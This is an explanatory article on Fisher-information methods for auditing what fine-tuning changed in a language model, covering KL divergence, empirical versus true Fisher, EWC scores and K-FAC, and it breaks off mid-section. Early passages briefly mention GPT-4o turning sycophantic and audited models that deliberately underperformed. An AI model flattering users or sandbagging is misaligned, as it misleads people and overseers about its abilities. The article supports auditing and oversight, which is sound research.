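# Using Fisher Information to Locate What Fine-Tuning Changed in a Model

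## What is Fisher information, and what does it mean to locate a change?

Fisher information measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to small changes in its parameters. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it in the 1920s, and it applies directly to language models because a language model is also a probability distribution with parameters. Its parameters are its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Given an input text x, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution, written p(y | x, θ), where θ is the list of all the weights.

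Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of data, for instance to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or answer medical questions. This changes the model's weights somewhat. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the update, written Δθ, or ΔW for a single weight matrix. The full update contains billions of small numbers, and we can't tell from these numbers alone which ones changed a particular behavior, such as the model's politeness or its willingness to help with a crime.

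Model diffing is the study of how two related models differ internally, usually one model before and after fine-tuning. It is named after diff tools, which show only the lines that changed between two versions of a program. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The hope was that safety reviewers could concentrate on how a model differs from one already in use, as code reviewers concentrate on changes to a program. Ordinary evaluations cover only the risks that somebody thought to test. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic in April 2025, and suggests that comparing it with the previous version might have flagged the change before release.

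Searching without such a comparison is hard. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) describes an exercise in which teams had to find 52 hidden biases in a reward model (a model that grades answers during training), and some teams failed after tens of researcher-hours. In another exercise, auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. The training data would help, but *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) points out that an operator, regulator or user may have to check what a model learned without that data. Many diffing methods compare the two models' activations or output scores. Fisher-based methods analyze the change in the weights, so they need the weights of both models.

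### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Measuring how much an update changed the outputs requires some notion of distance between two distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the base model gives each 50% while the fine-tuned model gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence from the base to the fine-tuned model is about 0.0204 nats.

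The Fisher matrix connects this distance to the weights. For one input and one output, the gradient ∇log p(y | x, θ) has an entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as that weight rises. Multiplying this column of numbers by itself laid on its side (the outer product) gives a square table with a row and a column for every weight. The Fisher matrix is the average of these tables:

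F = E[ ∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ ]

The average is over inputs x from a chosen dataset, called the reference data, and outputs y sampled from the model. Each diagonal entry of F is the average squared gradient for one weight. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much changes to two weights shift the probabilities of the same outputs in the same direction.

We can see why this matrix measures output change by expanding the KL divergence between p(θ) and p(θ + Δθ) in powers of Δθ. The constant term is zero because a distribution does not differ from itself. The first-order term is −E[∇log p]ᵀΔθ. Since ∇log p equals ∇p / p, its average under p is Σ p · (∇p / p) = Σ ∇p = ∇(Σ p), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This also follows from the fact that KL divergence is never negative, so it has its minimum at Δθ = 0, where a smooth function has zero slope.

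The second-order term is ½Δθᵀ(−E[∇²log p])Δθ. Differentiating ∇p / p once more gives ∇²log p = ∇²p / p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ. The average of ∇²p / p vanishes for the same reason as before, and what remains, with its sign reversed, is F. Hence for small updates

KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

The right-hand side is the Fisher-weighted change. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that which of the two models comes first in the KL divergence makes no difference to this order of accuracy, although in general it does. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, state that the error shrinks faster than the square of the update's length if the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and the same outputs stay possible throughout. Experiments are needed to determine how small a real fine-tuning update has to be for the formula to hold.

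Suppose the two-token model's single weight is the logit of the first token relative to the second (a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The Fisher value is then p(1 − p), where p is the first token's probability, so it is 0.25 at p = 0.5. Moving from 50% to 60% takes a shift of 0.405 in the logit, for which the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.405² ≈ 0.0205 nats, against an exact value of 0.0204. If the model had started at 99%, the Fisher value would have been 0.0099, and the same shift would have given about 0.0008 nats. A weight can therefore look insensitive merely because the model already assigns nearly all the probability to one answer on the inputs used.

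Many programs compute the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data instead of outputs drawn from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that despite its name it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, and that how closely the two agree depends on how closely the model matches the process that generated the data. In an example from Martens, a model predicts a bell curve of width 1 centred at θ, and the data is a single observation at 0. The Fisher value is 1 for every θ, because moving the curve always changes the predictions by the same amount. The empirical Fisher is θ², which is zero at θ = 0, where the model fits best. Someone using it to find sensitive weights would wrongly conclude at that point that the model's only weight has no effect.

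### Gauss–Newton, the Hessian and the size of the matrix

Work on neural networks often uses two other matrices for similar purposes. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which for a language model is the negative log-probability of the correct token. It splits into two parts if one treats the computation as a path from weights to logits to loss. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and S the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Then

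Hessian = E[JᵀSJ] + E[Σ (prediction error on token k) × (second derivatives of logit k)]

The term E[JᵀSJ] is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. It is the curvature the loss would have if the network's logits were linear in the weights. For the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, S depends on the predicted probabilities but not on which token is correct. The matrix is therefore the same whether labels are drawn from the model or taken from the data, and Martens shows that in this case it equals the Fisher matrix.

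The Hessian of the loss differs from the Fisher matrix unless the prediction errors cancel. Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference by the size of those errors, and it vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly. It also vanishes on average if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, because overestimates and underestimates then balance out. Otherwise, the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, whereas the Fisher-weighted change is never negative. An update can raise or lower the loss on labelled data, and the change in loss includes a first-order term. The Fisher matrix instead measures how far the outputs move from the base model's, whether they get better or worse.

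A model with n weights has a Fisher matrix with n² entries. For a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ numbers, which take up two million terabytes at two bytes each, or half that if we use the matrix's symmetry. Even a single 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, has 16.8 million weights and a Fisher block of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. In *Learning in the Fisher Subspace*, Feng, Lin and Kao (2026) call the full matrix computationally prohibitive and approximate it. Practical methods either keep only the diagonal or represent each layer's block by a few much smaller matrices. The method in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) uses smaller matrices, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of the square of that number.

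An auditor can compute ½ΔθᵀFΔθ without storing F. Martens describes how to multiply F by any vector by pushing the vector through a linearised forward pass of the network, multiplying the result by the small Fisher matrix of the output layer, and running a standard backward pass. Applying this to Δθ and taking half the dot product of the result with Δθ gives ½ΔθᵀFΔθ for the whole update. Setting Δθ to zero outside one layer gives the value for that layer alone. An auditor who has both models can also run them on the same inputs and measure the total KL divergence directly. Approximating F is useful for breaking that total down into contributions from a great many weights or directions without a separate calculation for each.

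### Movement, sensitivity and attribution

Someone who claims to have located a fine-tuning change may have found where the weights moved most, where the model is most sensitive, or which part of the movement produces a given behaviour. These are separate findings, and only the last attributes the behaviour to part of the change. An example with two weights is enough to show that the weight that moved most may not be the one to which the model is most sensitive.

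| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Movement, Δθ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Fisher value, F | 0.01 | 4 |
| Contribution, ½F(Δθ)² | 0.00125 nats | 0.005 nats |

Weight A moved ten times as far. Weight B contributed four times as much to the change in the outputs, because the model is 400 times as sensitive to it. A ranking by size of movement puts A on top, and a ranking by Fisher-weighted change puts B on top. (Treating the contributions as separate assumes that the off-diagonal entry linking the two weights is zero.)

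Movement is the easiest of these to measure. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) studied the fine-tuning of a language-model tutor and found that between 75% and 93% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) was in the output projection, the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into logits. The change per weight was 18 to 30 times larger there than in any of the model's 64 blocks. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had rewritten the readout and left the underlying computation alone. The weight measurements suggest this, but the outputs are better evidence. Of the 750 descriptions the model wrote for the cases in question, 748 were copied word for word from a bank of 100 training phrases.

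The total change in each part of a model can mislead because some parts are bigger than others. In a released medical model, *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) found 87.8% of the update energy in the feed-forward layers, but these layers also hold 87.4% of the weights compared, so the figure does little to locate the change. Relative change, the size of each update divided by the size of the original matrix, stood out most in the attention layers. The paper uses these figures to choose which parts to test and bases its claims about behaviour on interventions.

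The measured size of a weight change also depends on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without altering any output. Changes to the first layer's weights then look ten times as large, but the Fisher values there fall by a factor of 100, so the Fisher-weighted change stays the same. This is because, as Martens emphasises, KL divergence depends only on the predictions, not on how the weights are expressed.

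Sensitivity is a property of a model on some reference data, so an analyst can measure it before fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues computed average empirical Fisher scores for the layers of Llama models on mathematics and programming tasks. The scores were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again near the end. Such scores show where a small change would matter, but not where a particular update changed the model.

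Fisher scores do not reliably show where fine-tuning is useful. Pang and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the update of each chosen matrix to a product of two thin matrices. They applied it only in layers that change their input a great deal, which tend to have high Fisher scores. On the Llama model with 3 billion weights, average accuracy in mathematics was 66.9%, compared with 65.8% when LoRA was applied in every layer. Feng and colleagues got better results by starting LoRA from directions within each weight matrix that had low Fisher sensitivity. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns whole layers and the second concerns directions within a matrix. Both teams were trying to improve training, not to find what an earlier fine-tuning run had changed.

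Attributing a behaviour to one part of an update requires a measure of the behaviour and a comparison in which that part is present and the rest is absent. Grafting provides the comparison by copying the chosen part into the base model and testing whether the behaviour appears. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applied grafting to metacognition, a model's ability to judge whether it knows an answer. Grafting only the 10% of weights that had changed most recovered most of the improvement in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. In this case, ranking weights by how much they had changed identified the part that mattered, but the graft was needed to establish that it did.

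In other cases, the weights move but the predictions barely change. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared fine-tuning on random subsets of the weights with fine-tuning on carefully selected ones. The random subsets had a similar amount of effective weight change, yet the model's 25 most likely next tokens stayed almost the same. Fine-tuning the selected subsets changed the predictions more per weight than ordinary LoRA did. Most of the selected weights were in the lower layers, but the predictions read out at each layer changed most in the later layers. So a change may become visible several layers away from the weights that cause it.

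Successful interventions can also mislead about where a behavior is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined an earlier claim that truthfulness resides in only 16 attention heads by searching for the best possible edit to those heads' activations. The edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, but the paper concludes that this result does not support the claim, because an edit can succeed at a place that is not special. This objection applies somewhat less to a graft, which copies a change that fine-tuning made instead of searching for a new one. A graft still needs a control, such as a graft of equal size from elsewhere in the update.

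### Why a behaviour needs its own measure

KL divergence adds up all changes in the output distribution, regardless of what they mean. Suppose that changing weight A makes the model comply with some requests it used to refuse, while changing weight B makes it write "cannot" where it used to write "can't". B accounts for four times as many nats, but A accounts for the entire change in refusals. No refinement of the Fisher matrix would reveal which weight affected refusals, because the formula doesn't distinguish refusals from contractions. The auditor needs a separate measure, such as the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

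The Fisher-weighted change also omits the direction of an update. Because it is quadratic, moving a weight by +0.05 or by −0.05 gives the same number of nats, even though one may raise the refusal rate and the other lower it. For a small update, the change in the refusal rate is approximately the gradient of that rate multiplied by Δθ. This product has a sign, and the Fisher matrix does not contain it.

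Choosing the reference data narrows the problem. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give each skill, such as refusal or medical accuracy, its own prompts and ideal responses, and hence its own Fisher matrix. They define a model's competence at a skill as the average log-probability it assigns to the ideal responses. If the base model already matches the ideal responses exactly, the loss of competence after a small update equals ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F computed on that skill's prompts. They describe this assumption as idealised, and it would often be false in an audit. If the base model refuses too rarely, fine-tuning that corrects this also produces a positive KL divergence. Changes in the wording of refusals also add to the divergence, even when every prompt is a harmful request.

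KL divergence bounds how much behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given kind of response can shift by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses. If that divergence is 0.005 nats, the refusal rate on the same prompts could have changed by anywhere from zero to five percentage points.

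## What does an EWC importance score say about a single weight?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a training method meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed limiting changes to the weights that matter most to the old task. They measured how much weight i matters by its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, F_ii, which is the weight's EWC importance score. They compare the method to attaching each weight to its old value by a spring, with stiffer springs for weights with higher scores.

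### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and will next learn task B from data D_B. A Bayesian treats the weights as uncertain and asks how probable each setting of them is, given the data. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is the training loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second term contains everything the old data imply about the weights. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution by a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on its peak. Training on task A ends near such a peak, at weights θ_A. The slope there is zero, so expanding to second order leaves

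−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A) + constant

where H contains the second derivatives of the left-hand side. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the remaining steps. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is approximately the number of training examples times F, plus a term for whatever one assumed about the weights before seeing data. EWC ignores that last term, sets the off-diagonal entries of F to zero, and replaces the number of examples by an adjustable strength λ. The network then learns task B by minimising

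L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_ii (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

In this Gaussian, a weight's score is inversely proportional to its variance. A high score means that the old data leave only a narrow range of plausible values for the weight if all the other weights are held fixed.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. A penalty that treated all weights alike left the network too little freedom to learn the new task, while the Fisher-weighted penalty let it learn the new task and retain the old one. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence. Ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one, whereas agents with EWC learned several, though they scored lower than ten separately trained networks. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting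 in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on digit tasks, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

For three or more tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights the network had after learning that task. Huszár shows that this counts task A twice, because the penalty for task A had already pulled the weights learned for task B towards θ_A. Repeating the Laplace approximation consistently gives a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with the scores of all earlier tasks added together. The separate penalties favour the oldest tasks, although tuning λ can hide this. In a 2018 reply, listed in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022), Kirkpatrick and colleagues defend their penalty as empirically valid. The dispute does not affect an audit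 of a single fine-tuning run, which compares only two sets of weights.

### Reusing the penalty as an audit score

EWC computes its scores before training and uses them to restrain an update. An auditor already has the update and can put it into the same formula. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, point out that, apart from λ, the penalty is the Fisher-weighted change with the off-diagonal terms left out:

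KL ≈ ½ Σ F_ii Δθ_i²

The auditor would rank the weights by F_ii·Δθ_i², with F_ii computed on the base model, as in the earlier comparison of weights A and B. (The factor of ½ does not affect the ranking.) This extends EWC beyond its experiments, which tested whether the scores protect old skills, not whether they identify the weights behind a new behaviour. How well the sum of F_ii·Δθ_i² over all weights tracks even forgetting would also need a separate test.

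Kirkpatrick and colleagues came close to locating something when they measured how much the Fisher matrices of two tasks overlapped at each depth of a network. Two nearly identical digit tasks relied on similar weights throughout. When the tasks differed more, the overlap shrank in the early layers, but both tasks still used the layers near the output. These results show where each task is sensitive to the weights, but the experiment did not measure a weight update.

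EWC computes F on the old task's data. An auditor who does the same will find where fine-tuning disturbed the old skill. To study a new behaviour, the auditor needs prompts that elicit it, but the Bayesian derivation does not hold for those prompts because the base weights are not at a peak for the new data. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) argues that when training on a new task, the gradient is not zero, so a second-order score misses the main source of the update. The KL formula still holds with the true Fisher matrix, but the score no longer approximates the change in skill.

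Wang and colleagues try another score, which divides the size of a weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. This score and the squared-gradient score can rank weights in opposite orders. A weight whose gradient is +2 on half the examples and −2 on the other half has a squared-gradient score of 4 but a new score of 0. A weight whose gradient is 0.1 on every example has a squared-gradient score of 0.01 and a new score of 1. The first weight matters to many individual answers, but training would not push it in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues used each score to pick the 0.1% of weights to train in models with 2 to 14 billion weights, and report that the new one preserved the models' existing abilities better. Because they chose the weights before training, the result does not show which score better explains an update afterwards.

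### Five ways to compute the diagonal

The definition of F_ii averages over inputs and, for each input, over outputs drawn from the model. Implementations take different shortcuts in computing both averages. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five versions of the computation on two image benchmarks, Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Each benchmark splits ten classes into five tasks of two classes, and the network learns the tasks in order, with a separate output layer for each. Van de Ven ran every version with 30 random seeds and many values of λ. The table gives the average final accuracy at the best λ, and the training time on Split CIFAR-10.

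| Version | Inputs | Labels | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All | Every class, weighted by its predicted probability | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Subsampled | 500 | Every class, weighted by its predicted probability | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | All | One class drawn from the model | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | All | The correct class | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
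| Batched | All | The correct class, with gradients combined over 128 examples before squaring | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | – | – | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

Every version prevents most of the forgetting. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact version beats the empirical one by 1.63 points, which van de Ven considers substantial. The standard errors are 0.65 and 0.77, so if the runs are independent, the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is fairly weak evidence. The subsampled version seems to offer the best trade-off between performance and training time. It adds 41 seconds to training, about as much as the batched version, and comes within 0.34 points of the exact one. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer inputs over taking shortcuts with the labels.

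On Split MNIST, the versions tie on best accuracy, but the batched version needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Tuning λ compensates for such differences in EWC, but an auditor has no λ to tune, and one program's score for a weight may be hundreds of times smaller than another's. Scores in nats therefore require a correctly scaled estimate of the true Fisher matrix. A ranking of weights doesn't depend on the overall scale, but it can change if a shortcut shrinks some weights' scores more than others. Van de Ven's experiments measured accuracy and did not compare rankings.

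Batching shrinks some scores more than others. PyTorch, a popular programming library, normally returns one gradient for a whole batch, and some programs square that instead of squaring each example's gradient. For the weight with gradients of +2 and −2, squaring first gives an average of 4, while averaging the pair first gives 0. If a program averages 128 gradients that are as often positive as negative, the squared result is about 128 times too small, but if the gradients are all equal, the score doesn't shrink. Van de Ven found batching in two widely used libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and suspects that it is the most common version in research on continual learning. Drawing labels from the model would mostly fix the problem. Each example's gradient would then average zero over the possible labels, so the cross terms between examples would cancel on average, leaving a known factor of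 the batch size and some extra noise.

For a language model, the exact version is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text with 1,000 positions would require 100 million gradients, one for each possible token at each position. Drawing one token from the model at each position requires only 1,000 gradients and gives an estimate that is correct on average. Researchers often use the labels in the data instead. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts stored in a language model, computes empirical scores from 1,000 multiple-choice questions and processes the questions one at a time to avoid the batching problem.

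A small sample of text can be enough to estimate roughly which weights have high scores, but it is less reliable for ranking the highest-scoring weights. In *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024) computed the empirical Fisher scores of BERT, an early language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles and on random parts of it. Among the top 5% of weights, scores from 1% of the text had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores from all of it, and scores from 0.1% of the text had an average correlation of 0.76. Among the top 0.25% of weights, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.29. An auditor interested in a short list of weights would want to repeat the calculation on different samples to see whether the list changes.

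Readers can't reliably tell from the name which version of the Fisher a paper used. Kunstner and colleagues note that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version in which only the inputs come from data and the outputs come from the model. Machine-learning researchers call that version the Fisher. Some machine-learning papers also drop the word "empirical". For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the name "diagonal Fisher" for a formula that averages over the labels in the data.

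### The dispute over the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues object that using the correct labels can give the wrong sensitivities even for a well-trained model. The empirical Fisher converges to the true one if the model can represent the real probabilities and has enough data, relative to its size, to learn them. Large networks can instead fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings the gradient on each training example, and therefore every empirical score, close to zero even though the loss surface still has curvature. High accuracy does not rule the problem out. In their examples with logistic regression, a simple classifier, the empirical Fisher was close to the true Fisher for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and far off for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy.

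Chaudhry and colleagues had earlier defended the empirical Fisher. They argue that at a good optimum the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct label, so a label drawn from the model usually matches the one in the data. They also concede that the empirical Fisher approaches zero at any optimum, and that this can leave EWC with almost no penalty. Their method averages the scores over training to reduce the problem.

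Both sides can be right, as in the two-token model whose only weight is a logit. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the true Fisher value is 0.0099. When the data always contain the correct token, the empirical value is 0.01² = 0.0001. Both values are near zero, as the defence implies, but they differ by a factor of 99. If the other token appears in 1% of the data, matching the model's prediction, the empirical value is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, equal to the true value. If it appears in 10% of the data, the empirical value is about 0.098, ten times too high.

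These errors can reverse the ranking of two weights. Suppose weight U affects only answers the model is 99% sure of, weight V affects only answers it is 60% sure of, and U has ten times as much influence on the logit. The true Fisher values are 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99 for U and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for V. If the model's preferred answer is always correct, the empirical values are 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 for U and 0.4² = 0.16 for V. U has the higher true score, but V's empirical score is 16 times U's.

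Researchers still justify the empirical version with an argument that is hard to reconcile with this example. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, derives it by assuming that the model is certain of the correct label. If the model were certain, its gradient on that label would be zero, so both versions of the score would be zero.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows the vanishing scores in a trained image classifier. A heat map of the EWC scores in its output layer was nearly blank, even for the weights that produced the correct class. Liu and Chang propose reversing the signs of the logits while computing the scores, which makes the gradient large when the model is confident and correct. In one setting, this raised accuracy after the last task from 5.76% to 58.94%. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline,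 since they built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batched version. The modified score is no longer a Fisher value, so an auditor could not read it as a contribution in nats.

In an audit, the empirical Fisher seems safest for a base model on ordinary text, where the next token is often uncertain and the model's probabilities may be roughly right. It is likely to fail for a fine-tuned model on a small dataset that the model has nearly memorised. It can also mislead when the auditor runs the base model on responses typical of the fine-tuned model. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher equals the variance of the gradients plus the square of their average. If the base model assigns the responses low probability, the average gradient may be large, and the score then partly reflects how strongly training on them would push a weight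 instead of how sensitive the outputs are to it.

Saving compute is not a good reason to accept the risks of the empirical Fisher. Chaudhry and colleagues rejected the true Fisher because it requires several backward passes per input, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that a single label drawn from the model gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of compute as the empirical Fisher. In van de Ven's experiments on Split CIFAR-10, the sampled and empirical versions both took 817 seconds. The sampled version was 0.49 points more accurate, too small a difference to settle which is better for preventing forgetting. For an auditor estimating KL divergence, the derivation is still a reason to prefer sampled labels.

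### What the missing off-diagonal terms can hide

Even a perfect diagonal omits how weights act together. Suppose two weights have this Fisher matrix:

F = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

Each weight has a score of 1. The entry −0.9 means that raising one weight shifts the output probabilities in nearly the opposite way from raising the other. Two updates that change each weight by the same amount then have very different effects:

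(0.1, 0.1): ½(0.01 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.001 nats

(0.1, −0.1): ½(0.01 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.019 nats

The diagonal estimate is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01 nats for both updates. That is ten times the true value for the first update, where the changes cancel, and about half the true value for the second, where they reinforce each other.

Grafting only the first weight's change into the base model would cause a divergence of ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 nats in either case. For the update (0.1, 0.1), that is five times the divergence caused by the whole update. So half of F_ii·Δθ_i² is the approximate KL divergence that would result if fine-tuning had changed only this weight. It is not the weight's share of the total, and when weights interact strongly, there may be no natural way to divide the total into shares.

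The example also shows why a high score does not make a weight indispensable. In the Gaussian behind EWC, the first weight has a variance of 1 if the second stays fixed, but 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 if the second can adjust, because the second can offset much of the effect of changing the first.

For n weights, the full Fisher-weighted change can be anywhere from zero to n times the diagonal estimate. It reaches the upper limit when every weight's change pushes the output probabilities in the same direction by the same amount. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once towards the same target outputs, so their effects might often reinforce each other, which would make the diagonal estimate too low. An auditor can test this conjecture in a particular case by computing ½ΔθᵀFΔθ for the whole update with Fisher-vector products and comparing the result with the diagonal sum.

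Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how ignoring interactions between weights affects EWC in its original use, reducing forgetting. They trained a small network on 50 versions of the digit task and compared a diagonal penalty, which ignores interactions, with one that includes interactions between weights in the same layer. The second penalty kept average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as training on all the tasks together. With a suitable λ, it also let the network do about equally well on the first and latest tasks, but they found no λ that achieved this balance with the diagonal penalty. The experiment tested only forgetting, but interactions strong enough to affect forgetting could also distort an auditor's ranking of weights.

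Tests that disturb the weights suggest that high scores are informative. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of game-playing agents, and performance fell less when they put more of the noise on low-scoring weights than when they spread it evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that disturbing only the top 0.25% of BERT's weights distorted its loss surface about as much as disturbing the top 40%, while disturbing randomly chosen weights had no such consistent effect.

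Low scores are less reliable. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only to weights whose scores implied no effect on the output, it did as much damage as noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They conclude that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. The off-diagonal terms that EWC ignores cannot explain this result if the scores were exactly zero, because a weight with F_ii = 0 also has zeros in the rest of its row of the Fisher matrix. More likely, the noise was too large for the local approximation to hold, or the agents met situations missing from the data used to compute the scores.

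A weight near the top of the list is therefore one whose change, made alone, would noticeably alter the outputs on the reference data. Undoing that change may not restore the old outputs, because other weights may have compensated for it or may produce the same effect. An auditor also can't safely ignore the bottom of the list. Suppose one weight contributes 0.005 nats by itself and 100 others contribute 0.00001 nats each. The single weight scores 500 times higher than any of the others, but if those 100 all shift the outputs in the same direction, together they contribute 0.1 nats, 20 times as much as the single weight. Scoring groups or directions can reveal such combinations. It also avoids relying on individual weights, which a rotation of a layer's internal coordinates can make arbitrary.

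## What does K-FAC add by scoring directions instead of weights?

A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. If we choose the directions well, their contributions to the KL divergence add up. The earlier pair of interacting weights had the Fisher matrix [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]. Its eigenvectors (the directions that the matrix scales without turning) are the direction in which both weights move together and the one in which they move oppositely. Their eigenvalues, the scaling factors, are 0.1 and 1.9. The update (0.1, 0.1) lies entirely along the first direction and has a squared length of 0.02, so it contributes ½ × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 nats. This is the correct total, and the two weights' separate scores added up to ten times as much.

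Nobody can compute the eigenvectors of the full Fisher matrix of a large model. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates them one layer at a time. James Martens and Roger Grosse developed it in 2015 to speed up training.

### From one layer's gradient to G ⊗ A

Consider a weight matrix W that receives a column of activations a, the internal values arriving from earlier in the network, and produces the outputs s = Wa. The weight in row i and column j multiplies a_j and adds the result to s_i. If g_i is the rate at which the log-probability rises with s_i, then the gradient for this weight is g_i·a_j. For the whole matrix,

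∇_W log p = g aᵀ

For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so 8,192 numbers determine the gradients of all 16.8 million weights in a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

The Fisher entry linking the weight at (i, j) to the weight at (k, l) is the average product of their gradients, E[g_i a_j g_k a_l]. If we list the weights row by row, these entries form the matrix

F_W = E[(g gᵀ) ⊗ (a aᵀ)]

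The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix by that entry times a full copy of the second. Up to this point the formula is exact. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, set out the approximation that follows, which replaces the average of a product by the product of two averages:

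F_W ≈ E[g gᵀ] ⊗ E[a aᵀ] = G ⊗ A

The approximation would be exact if activations and gradients were independent. G is the gradient covariance and A is the activation covariance, where "covariance" means the average outer product without subtracting the mean. As in the definition of the Fisher matrix, the averages run over the reference data and over outputs drawn from the model. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, G and A together have 33.6 million entries, about eight million times fewer than the exact block.

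A language model applies the same matrix at every position in a text, so the gradient for a whole text is a sum of outer products. Implementations commonly treat each position as a separate example and average over them. This drops the interactions between positions and gives a score in nats per token.

### The curvature basis and its errors

The eigenvectors of G ⊗ A can be computed from those of the two small matrices. Let u_i be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ_i, and v_j those of A, with eigenvalues μ_j. Each pair gives an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λ_i μ_j. Written in the shape of W, this eigenvector is the rank-one matrix u_i v_jᵀ. The curvature basis is the set of these matrices, ordered from highest to lowest eigenvalue.

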